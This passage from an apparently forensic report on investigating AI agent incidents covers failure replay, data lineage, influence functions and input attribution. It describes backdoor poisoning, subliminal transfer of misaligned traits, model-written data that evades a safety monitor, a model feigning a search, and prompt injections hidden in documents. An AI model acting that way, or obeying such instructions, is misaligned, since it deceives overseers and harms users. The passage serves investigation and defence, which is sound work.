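Luan and colleagues measured how often agent failures recur, using 536 failed runs from three systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. All three systems used the same model at temperature zero. When the researchers restarted a task from the beginning, the same failure recurred in 67.97 per cent of attempts. When they replayed the recorded results up to the faulty step and let the agents continue from there, it recurred in 80.78 per cent. The failure recurred in all three attempts for 41.42 per cent of cases with full restarts and 52.43 per cent with replay. Replay helped more when there was more history to restore. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its verdicts confirmed five errors, all of them repeats it had missed.

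Successes do not always repeat either. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests models on aircraft emergency procedures, 268 of 876 pairings of a model with a task had both successes and failures over three runs. *ScienceIDE* (2026) found the same in 28.0 per cent of pairings on scientific coding tasks.

Some of the variation comes from outside the model. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the original request normally but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. Payment systems are even harder to replay, because using the real system might move money again. Shah's method excludes tools with real side effects.

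In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a second model invent the tools' replies. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to some services. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the second model worked without those aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent. The aids made the replies realistic, but they were still invented, so a report to an auditor should state which replies were invented.

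Even a careful copy of a system can leave out something that affects the replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots at 24 points in simulated tasks where tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each snapshot with a fixed script in place of a model. Restored copies of the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had omitted the computer's place in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. Once they saved that too, every difference disappeared. An investigator therefore has to compare replays with the original trace, not only with each other. The omission never changed the final result of a task, so it may not matter for every question. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier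 replay method that reported how closely its restored runs matched the originals.

A developer with full access can also get the rates badly wrong. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations, regenerated the last response with a new model, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. Their worst prediction was for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

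### Rare harms, duplicate causes and recognisable tests

If a harmful action occurs once in 10,000 replays, an investigator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If 200 runs produce no harmful actions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. Starting from the context of the incident helps, because the harm is probably more likely there than in ordinary traffic. But if the unchanged version never reproduces the harm, the replay is inconclusive, because it cannot show whether removing a document makes the harm rarer.

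The investigator also has to allow for duplicate causes, each of which is enough on its own. If the invented rates had been 31 per cent with both factors, 30 per cent with either one alone and 1 per cent with neither, only the fourth version, with neither factor, would have shown that they mattered. Each additional suspected factor doubles the number of versions, so testing every combination of five takes 32 versions, or 6,400 runs at 200 each. It makes sense to start with two versions, one with every factor present and one with every factor removed, and to test the others only if the rates in those two differ.

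A model may also behave differently if it recognises the replay as a test, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that this could stop test results from predicting behaviour in use. Replays of real conversations seem less likely to be recognised as tests than scenarios written for testing. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The rate for their regenerated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. An investigator should therefore reuse the recorded text wherever possible instead of writing a tidier version of the incident.

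### Can someone just read the trace?

Replays take time and access, so investigators may instead ask an expert or another model to read the trace and identify the step that went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested automated methods for this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but the highest accuracy for the faulty step was 14.2 per cent. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of the faulty step as the earliest one where a corrected action would have turned the failure into a success, which is a but-for test that cannot be run by reading the trace alone.

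Scores on newer benchmarks are higher but may not mean much. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, whose makers created failures by inserting one error into each run. On one of its agent systems, three general-purpose models found the error in 56 to 59 per cent of runs. A simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step in isolation found it every time, because inserting the errors had left traces in the wording. Smaller models trained on the benchmark's answers also scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. A vendor's claim of near-perfect accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that its tool will work on a real incident.

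Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked such judgements against replays. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent about 331 times per run from many different points, and measured how its chance of success changed. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the same traces and named the step they judged to be the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers picked the step where the chance of success fell most, and at 66 per cent of the steps they named, it didn't fall. A human reader did little better. Of the 10 steps tested from that reader's answers, 5 showed no fall. The models tended to pick the moment when the agent stated or acted on a wrong idea, but the chance of success had usually fallen earlier, often while the agent was just reading files.

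Only 74 per cent of the selected runs could be rebuilt for replay, and in simulations the full procedure identified the exact worst step just 28 per cent of the time. One reason is that many failures have no single worst step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps. In all 47 runs, however, Shen and colleagues could locate the point after which the agent almost never recovered. For the unauthorised transaction, the equivalent would be the last step from which the assistant still had a reasonable chance of not making the payment. The firm could check whether a control at that step would have stopped the payment.

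## Data lineage and tracing behaviour to training data

In the worked example of replays, the harm depended on both the suspect document and the fine-tuning. Swapping the fine-tuned model for the base model tests the whole fine-tuning set at once, but an auditor will also want to know which examples in it mattered and how they got there. Data lineage, the record of where the data came from and how people changed it, can show how the examples entered the set, while training-data attribution is an attempt to estimate which ones mattered.

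### What lineage records hold

A lineage record traces data from its source to the model. For each batch of fine-tuning examples, the provider in the advisory example would want to know who supplied it, under what licence, when it arrived, and any later changes, such as filtering, labelling or rewriting. A hash for each version of the dataset lets an investigator check that the archived file is the one used in training. The record also has to link dataset versions to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Otherwise the provider could have a complete history of its data and still not know which version produced the model the firm was using.

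Developers keep this information in several forms. A datasheet describes a dataset's contents, collection method and unsuitable uses. A model card gives a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. An AI bill of materials lists the components of a system, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries, with their versions and suppliers. A developer can also sign a model file by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. Anyone can then check that the file came from that key holder and that nobody has changed it since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend all of these for preserving evidence.

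A model card may name a dataset, but it won't identify 200 bad examples inside it. A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer can unknowingly sign poisoned weights.

Ordinary business records can fill some of the gaps. Staeves and colleagues list the traces that buying or making a dataset can leave, including access logs on the seller's server, negotiations with a data broker, payments, and recruitment notices for data labellers. Any company that handled the data may still have copies, even if the developer has deleted its own.

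Data lineage is most conclusive when it rules out a cause. If a batch arrived in June and the provider finished training in May, the batch cannot have caused the steering. If the batch went into training, lineage shows only that it could have influenced the model. The model may have learned nothing from it, or learned the same behaviour from other data.

The Forensic AI Life Cycle, the model behind the catalogue in *FALC*, sorts evidence by the development stage that produced it. The table gives Staeves and colleagues' assessments of forensic techniques for the questions most closely related to training.

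| Question | Techniques for analysing the evidence |
|---|---|
| Where did the data come from, and how did the developer get it? | Established |
| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Established |
| What state was the data in when it arrived? | Existing techniques need adapting |
| How did people change the data before training? | Existing techniques need adapting |
| How did an AI system that generated or labelled data change it? | New techniques needed |
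| What effect would the data have on the model? | New techniques needed |
| Did someone alter the training settings, and with what effect? | New techniques needed |
| Has the model memorised particular content? | New techniques needed |

The questions that need adapted techniques are difficult mainly because of the volume of data. Nobody can read a large training set, and Staeves and colleagues consider automated anomaly detection too unreliable to use instead. Determining how data affects a model is harder, because developers themselves largely try different training configurations and keep whichever works best. Staeves and colleagues know of no forensic technique that predicts the result.

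### How influence functions work

The obvious way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to train the model again without it and compare the two versions. Doing this for every example would take one training run per example. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate each example's effect from a single trained model.

The calculation starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted a piece of text. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that text, so a lower loss means a more likely output. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, has one number for each weight and shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The estimate then takes three steps:

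1. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over all *n* examples is as low as possible. At that point the examples' gradients cancel out.
2. Give one training example a tiny amount of extra importance, ε. Its gradient now pulls the weights towards a new balance. How far they move depends on how steeply the average loss rises when they change, which mathematicians describe with a table of numbers called the Hessian, H. The weights change by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(train).
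3. Multiply that change by the gradient of the output under investigation, ∇L(test), to get the change in that output's loss.

Dividing by ε gives the influence of the training example on the output:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The ᵀ means the calculation multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. An example has a large influence if it moved the weights in a direction that affects this output, after allowing for how strongly the rest of the training data counteracted that movement. A negative value means the example lowered the output's loss and so made the output more likely.

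Suppose a model has a single weight, the output's gradient is 3, the training example's gradient is 2 and H is 4. The influence is −3 × 2 / 4 = −1.5. Removing that example from a training set of 1,000 means setting ε to −1/1,000, so the loss should rise by 0.0015 and the output should become about 0.15 per cent less likely. Removing 200 examples like it should raise the loss by 0.3 and make the output about a quarter less likely. The estimate for 200 examples is much less certain, because the formula holds only for tiny changes and the remaining examples may make up for the missing ones.

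Some researchers leave out the minus sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines influence as the effect of reducing an example's importance, so a positive score marks an example that supported the output. A report that lists scores has to state which convention it follows, or an auditor could mistake supporting examples for opposing ones.

The formula needs the inverse of H, which is hard to compute for large models. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest ignores H and measures how similar the two gradients are. K-FAC and a refinement called EK-FAC treat each layer of the model separately and replace its part of H with two much smaller tables. TRAK compresses the gradients before comparing them.

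Even an exact calculation would rest on doubtful assumptions. The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train that far. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the standard mathematical corrections for this problem alter what the score estimates, so it no longer matches the effect of removing the example from the training data. That effect is also unstable, because two training runs on identical data can produce different models.

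### Matching text

A simpler approach searches the training data for text that resembles the output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models, finds passages in their published training data that match parts of an answer word for word. It is fast, and anyone can check the matches by reading them. But a match shows only that the words were in the training data. If the assistant told a client that the fraudulent product offered "steady returns with limited risk", the same phrase might appear in thousands of honest brochures.

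*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) distinguishes overlap in wording from causal influence. Yet text matching can be better than influence scores at finding the source of a fact. In several recent tests, BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that favours documents sharing uncommon words with the query, beat most of the gradient-based methods. A provider would be unwise to skip BM25, but should report its results as leads.

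### How well the scores predict retraining

The best check on an attribution is to remove the highest-scoring training examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens. This takes a lot of computation even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to find sentences that taught small models grammar indirectly. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random ones. The retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time on specialised chips.

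Another test is whether scores can predict the effects of removing many different sets of training examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses the results of 100 training runs, each on a different half of the data. The total score of the examples in each half should predict which runs did better on a given text.

Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed all the training sentences with a particular property, such as a grammatical pattern, and retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the property from them. They then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring examples had the right pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30 per cent in the largest model, while the keyword-search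 method BM25 found the right pattern every time. For facts such as the capital of Poland, the best figures were 35 per cent for a model trained on a general collection of texts and 26 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia.

Many of the high-scoring sentences with the wrong pattern still gave indirect support, as "The boy hurt his knee" might for "The boy hurt himself". With facts, however, K-FAC mostly picked out sentences that mentioned only one of the two things in question. For the Wikipedia model, these made up 66 per cent of the top ten, while sentences that mentioned both made up 19 per cent. In the advisory example, an honest document that merely names the fraudulent product could therefore score highly. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame".

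Their retraining also showed that a fact can be hard to remove. They deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. On facts that Wikipedia covered, the retrained model's accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent. It lost 261 facts but got others right for the first time, partly because the deletions had removed competing wrong answers. A provider that deletes every example mentioning the fraudulent product can't assume that the steering will stop.

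Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested what happens when many documents teach the same thing, as a set of poisoned examples might. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the correct document first about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10 per cent of its top 50 were correct. On the same measures, another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

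They traced much of the problem to the usual loss. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the gradient for that word is (1 − *p*) times what it would be under an alternative loss, the negative log-odds. A word that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it would under the alternative, so the methods can overlook the examples the model has learned best. The methods also average over a whole document, which dilutes the few words that express the fact. Using the alternative loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring words in each document increased the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

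Changing the loss also helped in a retraining test on another benchmark. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 8 per cent with TRAK's original loss and by 40 per cent with the alternative. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30 to 46 per cent. A provider that relied on the original TRAK ranking could have removed mostly the wrong documents and concluded that the training data hardly mattered.

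Overall, the evidence is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data. An auditor should ask which methods the provider tried, including any that found nothing.

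### Poisoned data that looks harmless

Deliberate poisoning is a harder test for both lineage and attribution, because the attacker wants the data to pass inspection. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how little poisoned data an attack needs, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. Here, the trigger was a certain phrase and the response was gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

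For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, there were about 155 million of them, and a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including any poisoned document. Lineage records would not help much either. Much training data comes from the public web, so a poisoned page could enter with an ordinary download, and its hash would match the recorded one because nobody changed the page afterwards.

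The result is also a problem for influence functions. Removing any one of the 250 documents would probably change very little, so, as with duplicate causes, an investigator has to suspect that the documents belong together and then score or remove them as a group. Saved checkpoints might help to date the attack, but the backdoor appeared only after the model had processed enough of the poisoned documents, so the earliest ones could be much further back in the training data.

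Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened one backdoor, so a model that the provider has updated since an incident may no longer show the behaviour that caused it.

Training examples can also teach a model something that their content doesn't show. In 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls. Teachers passed on misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developers intended, in the same way. Traits were transferred only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

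In such a case, text matching will find no matches, and an investigator who reads the examples will see only numbers. The most useful evidence is a lineage entry that identifies the model that generated the data. Many developers now train on text from other models, so an AI bill of materials that omits those models lacks important information.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied unwanted habits that Gemini had acquired during fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and, in a highly contrived test, blackmail. They concluded that both had largely come from the teacher model that wrote the example answers, but they still do not know which examples carry the habits. For some small groups of prompts, deleting the prompts and their answers did not remove the habits, but having a different teacher answer the same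 prompts did. Deletion and replacement can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same examples, so a provider should report which one it tested.

Developers commonly use automated monitors to look for harmful training data, but a lineage record showing that a batch passed screening is weak evidence that the batch was harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write data intended to make a small research model misaligned while passing a monitor similar to the company's own. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. However, Claude could practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker probably could not do, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.

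In all these cases, the suspect data contained the cause. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmless data can be part of the cause. They instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to a user with one particular name. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered 72 per cent of questions in German for users with that name and none for other users.

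Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the student cannot learn from them which one goes with German, and training tends to favour the task. The clean lists show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name. The extra training time was not responsible, since training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

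The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating to pass automatic grading, under a system prompt containing instructions to do so. Adding clean examples increased the student's misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent under that prompt, but not under a normal one. The experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, and in one run with more data, a different model learned the German habit from poisoned lists alone.

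A provider that tested the suspect batch by fine-tuning a fresh model on it alone could therefore wrongly clear it. Removing the clean lists would also have stopped the German answers, so the but-for test identifies both sets as causes, but it cannot show which supplier acted maliciously. Lineage can help because it shows who supplied each set and which model wrote it.

Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the amount of clean data made little difference in fine-tuning. The two results may be compatible. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets always included as many harmful requests without the trigger, which the model refused, as requests with it, so they already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

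### What the provider could say about the fine-tuning set

The firm in the advisory example can examine only its logs and settings, so it can only repeat what the provider has told it about the fine-tuning set, perhaps in a model card.

The provider can first use lineage to establish which dataset version the deployed model trained on, which batches mention the fraudulent product, and who supplied and approved them. It can then use attribution to rank the examples. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training example twice, once for a correct sentence and once for a nearly identical incorrect one, and ranked the examples by the difference. The provider could do the same with a reply that recommends the fraudulent product and the same reply naming a legitimate one. Examples that only teach the assistant to recommend investments should then score about the same on both.

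Those rankings would give the provider a list of training examples that may have contributed to the behaviour. To test them, it could fine-tune the base model again without those examples, changing nothing else, and replay the incident on the new model. Fine-tuning sets are usually small enough to make this affordable, but repeating the original training of a large model is not. For comparison, the provider would also need to fine-tune one model on the full set and another with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed. It should train each version several times, because training runs vary.

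Suppose, using invented figures, that replays of the unauthorised transaction produced the harmful action 31 per cent of the time with the full training set, 30 per cent without the random examples and 3 per cent without the suspect examples. This result would show that the suspect examples, as a group, were a but-for cause, and it would justify the provider's high confidence far better than an attribution score could. If the rate stayed at 31 per cent without the suspect examples, the provider could not yet rule out that they contributed, because other examples might teach the same behaviour.

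The firm and the regulator cannot repeat any of this without the provider's help. They can ask for the rankings from every method, the rates from every retrained version, and the hash of the fine-tuning set, preferably one that the provider lodged with a third party before the incident. Even then they would not know whether anyone had poisoned the data on purpose. Staeves and colleagues point out that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident. To find out, the provider would have to check the access logs, payments and correspondence that came with the batch.

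## Scoring which inputs mattered

The firm in the advisory example cannot search the provider's training data, but if it kept good logs, it has the text the assistant read before acting. Input attribution scores each part of that text. Security vendors and investigators like the scores because software can produce them quickly for almost any model. Researchers developed most of the methods for classifiers, which give an input a label or a single number, and later adapted them to language models.

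### How the methods work

Suppose a bank's monitoring software gives each payment a risk score. Its inputs, or features, include the amount, the time of day and whether the payee is new.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one payment, records the software's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, give the quantity that the fit makes as small as possible:

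Σ [*f*(x′) − *g*(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(*g*)

*f*(x′) is the model's actual score for an altered copy, and *g*(x′) is the weighted sum's estimate of that score. The factor π(x′) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(*g*) penalises explanations that use many features. The weighted sum is a local surrogate, so it may approximate the model well for payments like this one but be badly wrong for others.

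Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff between players. For feature *i* out of *n*, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |R|! (*n* − |R| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(R ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(R) ]

The sum runs over every set R of the other features, |R| is the number of features in R, and *v*(R) is the model's output when only those features are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of R come before *i*, and the second is how much the output changes when *i* is added to R. A Shapley value is the average change in output from adding a feature when features are added one at a time in random order. The values for all the features sum to the difference between the output with every feature and the output with none. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so SHAP, the usual software, works from a sample. A payment can't lack an amount, so SHAP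 replaces an absent feature with values from other payments.

Gradient methods need the model's weights. The gradient shows how steeply the output would rise if an input rose slightly. It can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even if the input mattered a great deal in getting it there. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested, deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input x̄ to the real input x:

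(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

where S is the model's output. Someone has to choose the baseline, and a different choice can give different scores.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "the software would have blocked this payment if the payee had been new", rather than scoring the inputs. It is the closest of the four to a but-for test, and anyone who can run the model can check it. But there are usually many such changes. A larger amount might also have led to a block, so whoever chooses which change to report decides which factor the auditor hears about.

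### Risk scores and language models

Security products already use these methods on classifiers. Palo Alto Networks' *Unlocking the Black Box* (2023) describes how the company uses SHAP to explain SmartScore, a model that rates the risk of each security incident. The company considers raw SHAP output too technical for general users, so another layer of software picks the best fit from a set of prepared explanations. For one incident, in which an attacker ran the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, the explanation listed the malware, the suspicious location it ran from and an unusual combination of alerts.

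That helps an analyst decide what to look at first, but it shows little about how the attacker got in because it only explains why the incident got a high score. The analyst also reads the prepared text instead of the SHAP values, so an auditor who wants to check the explanation needs both the values and the rules for choosing the text. If the firm in the advisory example had a payment monitor, SHAP could help explain why the monitor rated the unauthorised transaction as safe, but not why the assistant attempted it.

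To explain the assistant's action, an investigator has to apply attribution to the language model. The features are passages or sentences, often hundreds of them, and the meaning of each depends on the others. The output is a whole response, so most methods measure how each passage affects the probability of that exact wording. Under these methods, a different sentence recommending the same fraudulent product counts as a different output.

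### A worked example with two passages

Suppose the assistant retrieved two suspicious passages, A and B, and in replays the two together raise the chance of a harmful action from 2 to 42 per cent (the figures are invented). In case one, the increase requires both passages. In case two, either passage alone produces all of it.

| | Case one: both necessary | Case two: either sufficient |
|---|---|---|
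| Neither passage | 2% | 2% |
| A only | 2% | 42% |
| B only | 2% | 42% |
| Both passages | 42% | 42% |
| Drop when only one is removed | 40 points for each | 0 points for each |
| Shapley value | 20 points for each | 20 points for each |

With two passages there are two orderings, so the Shapley value of A is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. That is (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 points in case one and (40 + 0) / 2 = 20 points in case two. LIME's weighted sum, fitted to all four combinations with equal weight, also gives each passage 20 points in both cases, so it can't distinguish them either.

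In case one the firm can stop the harm by deleting either passage, while in case two it has to delete both. An auditor who sees only "A: 20, B: 20" cannot tell which case applies, or whether each passage adds 20 points by itself. Removing one passage at a time distinguishes the cases here, but used alone it would wrongly suggest that neither passage mattered in case two, as usually happens when either of two causes is enough. The four rates in the top half of the table distinguish all three possibilities, so a report should include them whenever there are few enough suspect passages to measure every combination.

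### Failures found in earlier work

Researchers had found serious problems with attribution well before the current generation of language models. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and produced the highlights again. In a second test, they trained models on shuffled labels, which forced the models to memorise wrong answers. If a method explains what a model has learned, its highlights should change greatly in both tests.

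The plain gradient passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, failed because it produced almost the same picture after the researchers randomized the weights. Integrated gradients fell in between. The highlights still showed the outline of a bird, but the scores no longer matched the originals on which parts counted for or against the label. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no model, makes similar pictures.

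Part of this result is disputed. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Yona and colleagues redesigned the weight test and found that guided backpropagation passed. The original finding is still a good reason not to accept highlights just because they look sensible. For a similar check on a language model, an auditor can ask for the same method to be run on the same text with an unrelated model. If the same passages score highest, the scores may reflect the text more than the model that acted.

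Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can hide from LIME and SHAP what a classifier bases its decisions on. Both methods query a model with altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. The researchers built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender on real data but switched to a harmless feature whenever a second model detected an altered input. They tested these on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants, and reported that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not mark race or gender as important in any test case, although every real decision depended on one of them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. The attack was tested on classifiers with a few named features, but an auditor of any system should compare the explanation with decisions on logged, unaltered inputs.

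Methods can also disagree when they are applied honestly. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84 per cent said they met conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree. That might make explanations less confusing, but if a developer can adjust the agreement during training, agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are right. Some disagreement is informative, as in the worked example, where Shapley values and one-at-a-time removal differ because they measure different things.

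Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more basic limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, final version 2024). Their theorems cover methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the total change in output, and linear, meaning the scores for two models added together are the sum of their separate scores. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any score a feature might receive and any behavior near the input, some model has both. For example, the payment amount could receive the same attribution in two payment monitors, even though the risk score rises with the amount in one and falls in the other. Someone who has only the attribution can't do better than guessing which monitor it came from.

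An investigator therefore can't use the score alone to predict what a changed input would do, but attribution is still useful because the investigator can usually run the model as well. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and suggests scoring groups of features together. In the advisory example, that would mean scoring A and B as a pair as well as separately.

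### Finding the passage behind an injected instruction

Newer methods apply attribution to everything in a language model's context. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on systems that look up documents, classifies these methods as traceback defences, which investigators use after a harmful output appears.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME for this purpose. The method deletes random sets of sentences from the context and measures the original response's probability each time. It converts each probability *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a weighted sum to the results, favouring explanations with few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences.

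Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that caused a statement from sources that support it. For example, a hidden instruction may cause an assistant to claim that a product is safe, while a brochure supports the claim. An investigator looking for the instruction would not find it in a list of citations, which would point to the brochure. In their tests of two kinds of prompt injection, their method ranked the injected text first more than 95 per cent of the time.

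In a harder test, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents averaging between about 10,600 and 18,400 words, then used each method to identify the five passages that contributed most. Their own method, TracLLM, divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the best and splits those again until only single passages remain. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, added a faster method to the same comparison. It uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier word affects the one a language model is processing. The table gives the range of results across three sets of documents.

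| Method | Share of named passages that were malicious | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 17–21% | 182–464 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orderings | 68–79% | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 72–90% | 362–648 |
| Each passage alone | 94–98% | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 19–44 |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because four copies of the instruction remained after every removal, as in case two of the worked example. Trying each passage alone did well because any one copy was enough. When the TracLLM team instead split the attack between two texts that worked only together, as in case one, trying each passage alone found 14 per cent of the malicious passages and TracLLM found 95 per cent. Investigators don't know in advance which case applies, so they need a method that tests combinations.

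These methods return a fixed number of passages, regardless of how many are malicious. With only one injected instruction, TracLLM returned five passages and still found most of the malicious text, but only 24 per cent of the passages it returned were malicious. If a firm presented all five to an auditor as causes, most of them would be harmless.

AttnTrace needs the model's weights, which a firm like the one in the advisory example does not have. Its designers therefore used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to trace the outputs of closed ones. For prompt injections that had worked on GPT-5, it found 92 per cent of the malicious passages. Another test used an 18,350-word paper in which researchers had hidden an instruction to write a positive review. GPT-4o-mini recommended acceptance, and AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage containing the instruction first.

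The success of a stand-in model probably depends on the injected text being an instruction that most models would respond to. If the provider's fine-tuning had trained the assistant to react to a particular harmless-looking phrase, a stand-in without that training would be unlikely to single it out.

Attackers may also adapt. AttnTrace tested malicious text optimised to control the response while attracting little attention from the model, and its method still ranked that text first every time. The method did less well when an instruction was split across several passages: about 80 per cent of the passages it named were malicious, and it found a similar share of the malicious passages. Since the same team designed both the method and the attacks, independent attackers might do better.

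An agent can take a harmful action many steps after reading the injected text. *AgentTracer* (2026) reconstructs the whole chain of steps from the text to the action. It uses the agent's reasoning text to link the steps, but ties each link to tool calls that ran, because the reasoning may not reflect why the agent acted.

### What a high or low score leaves open

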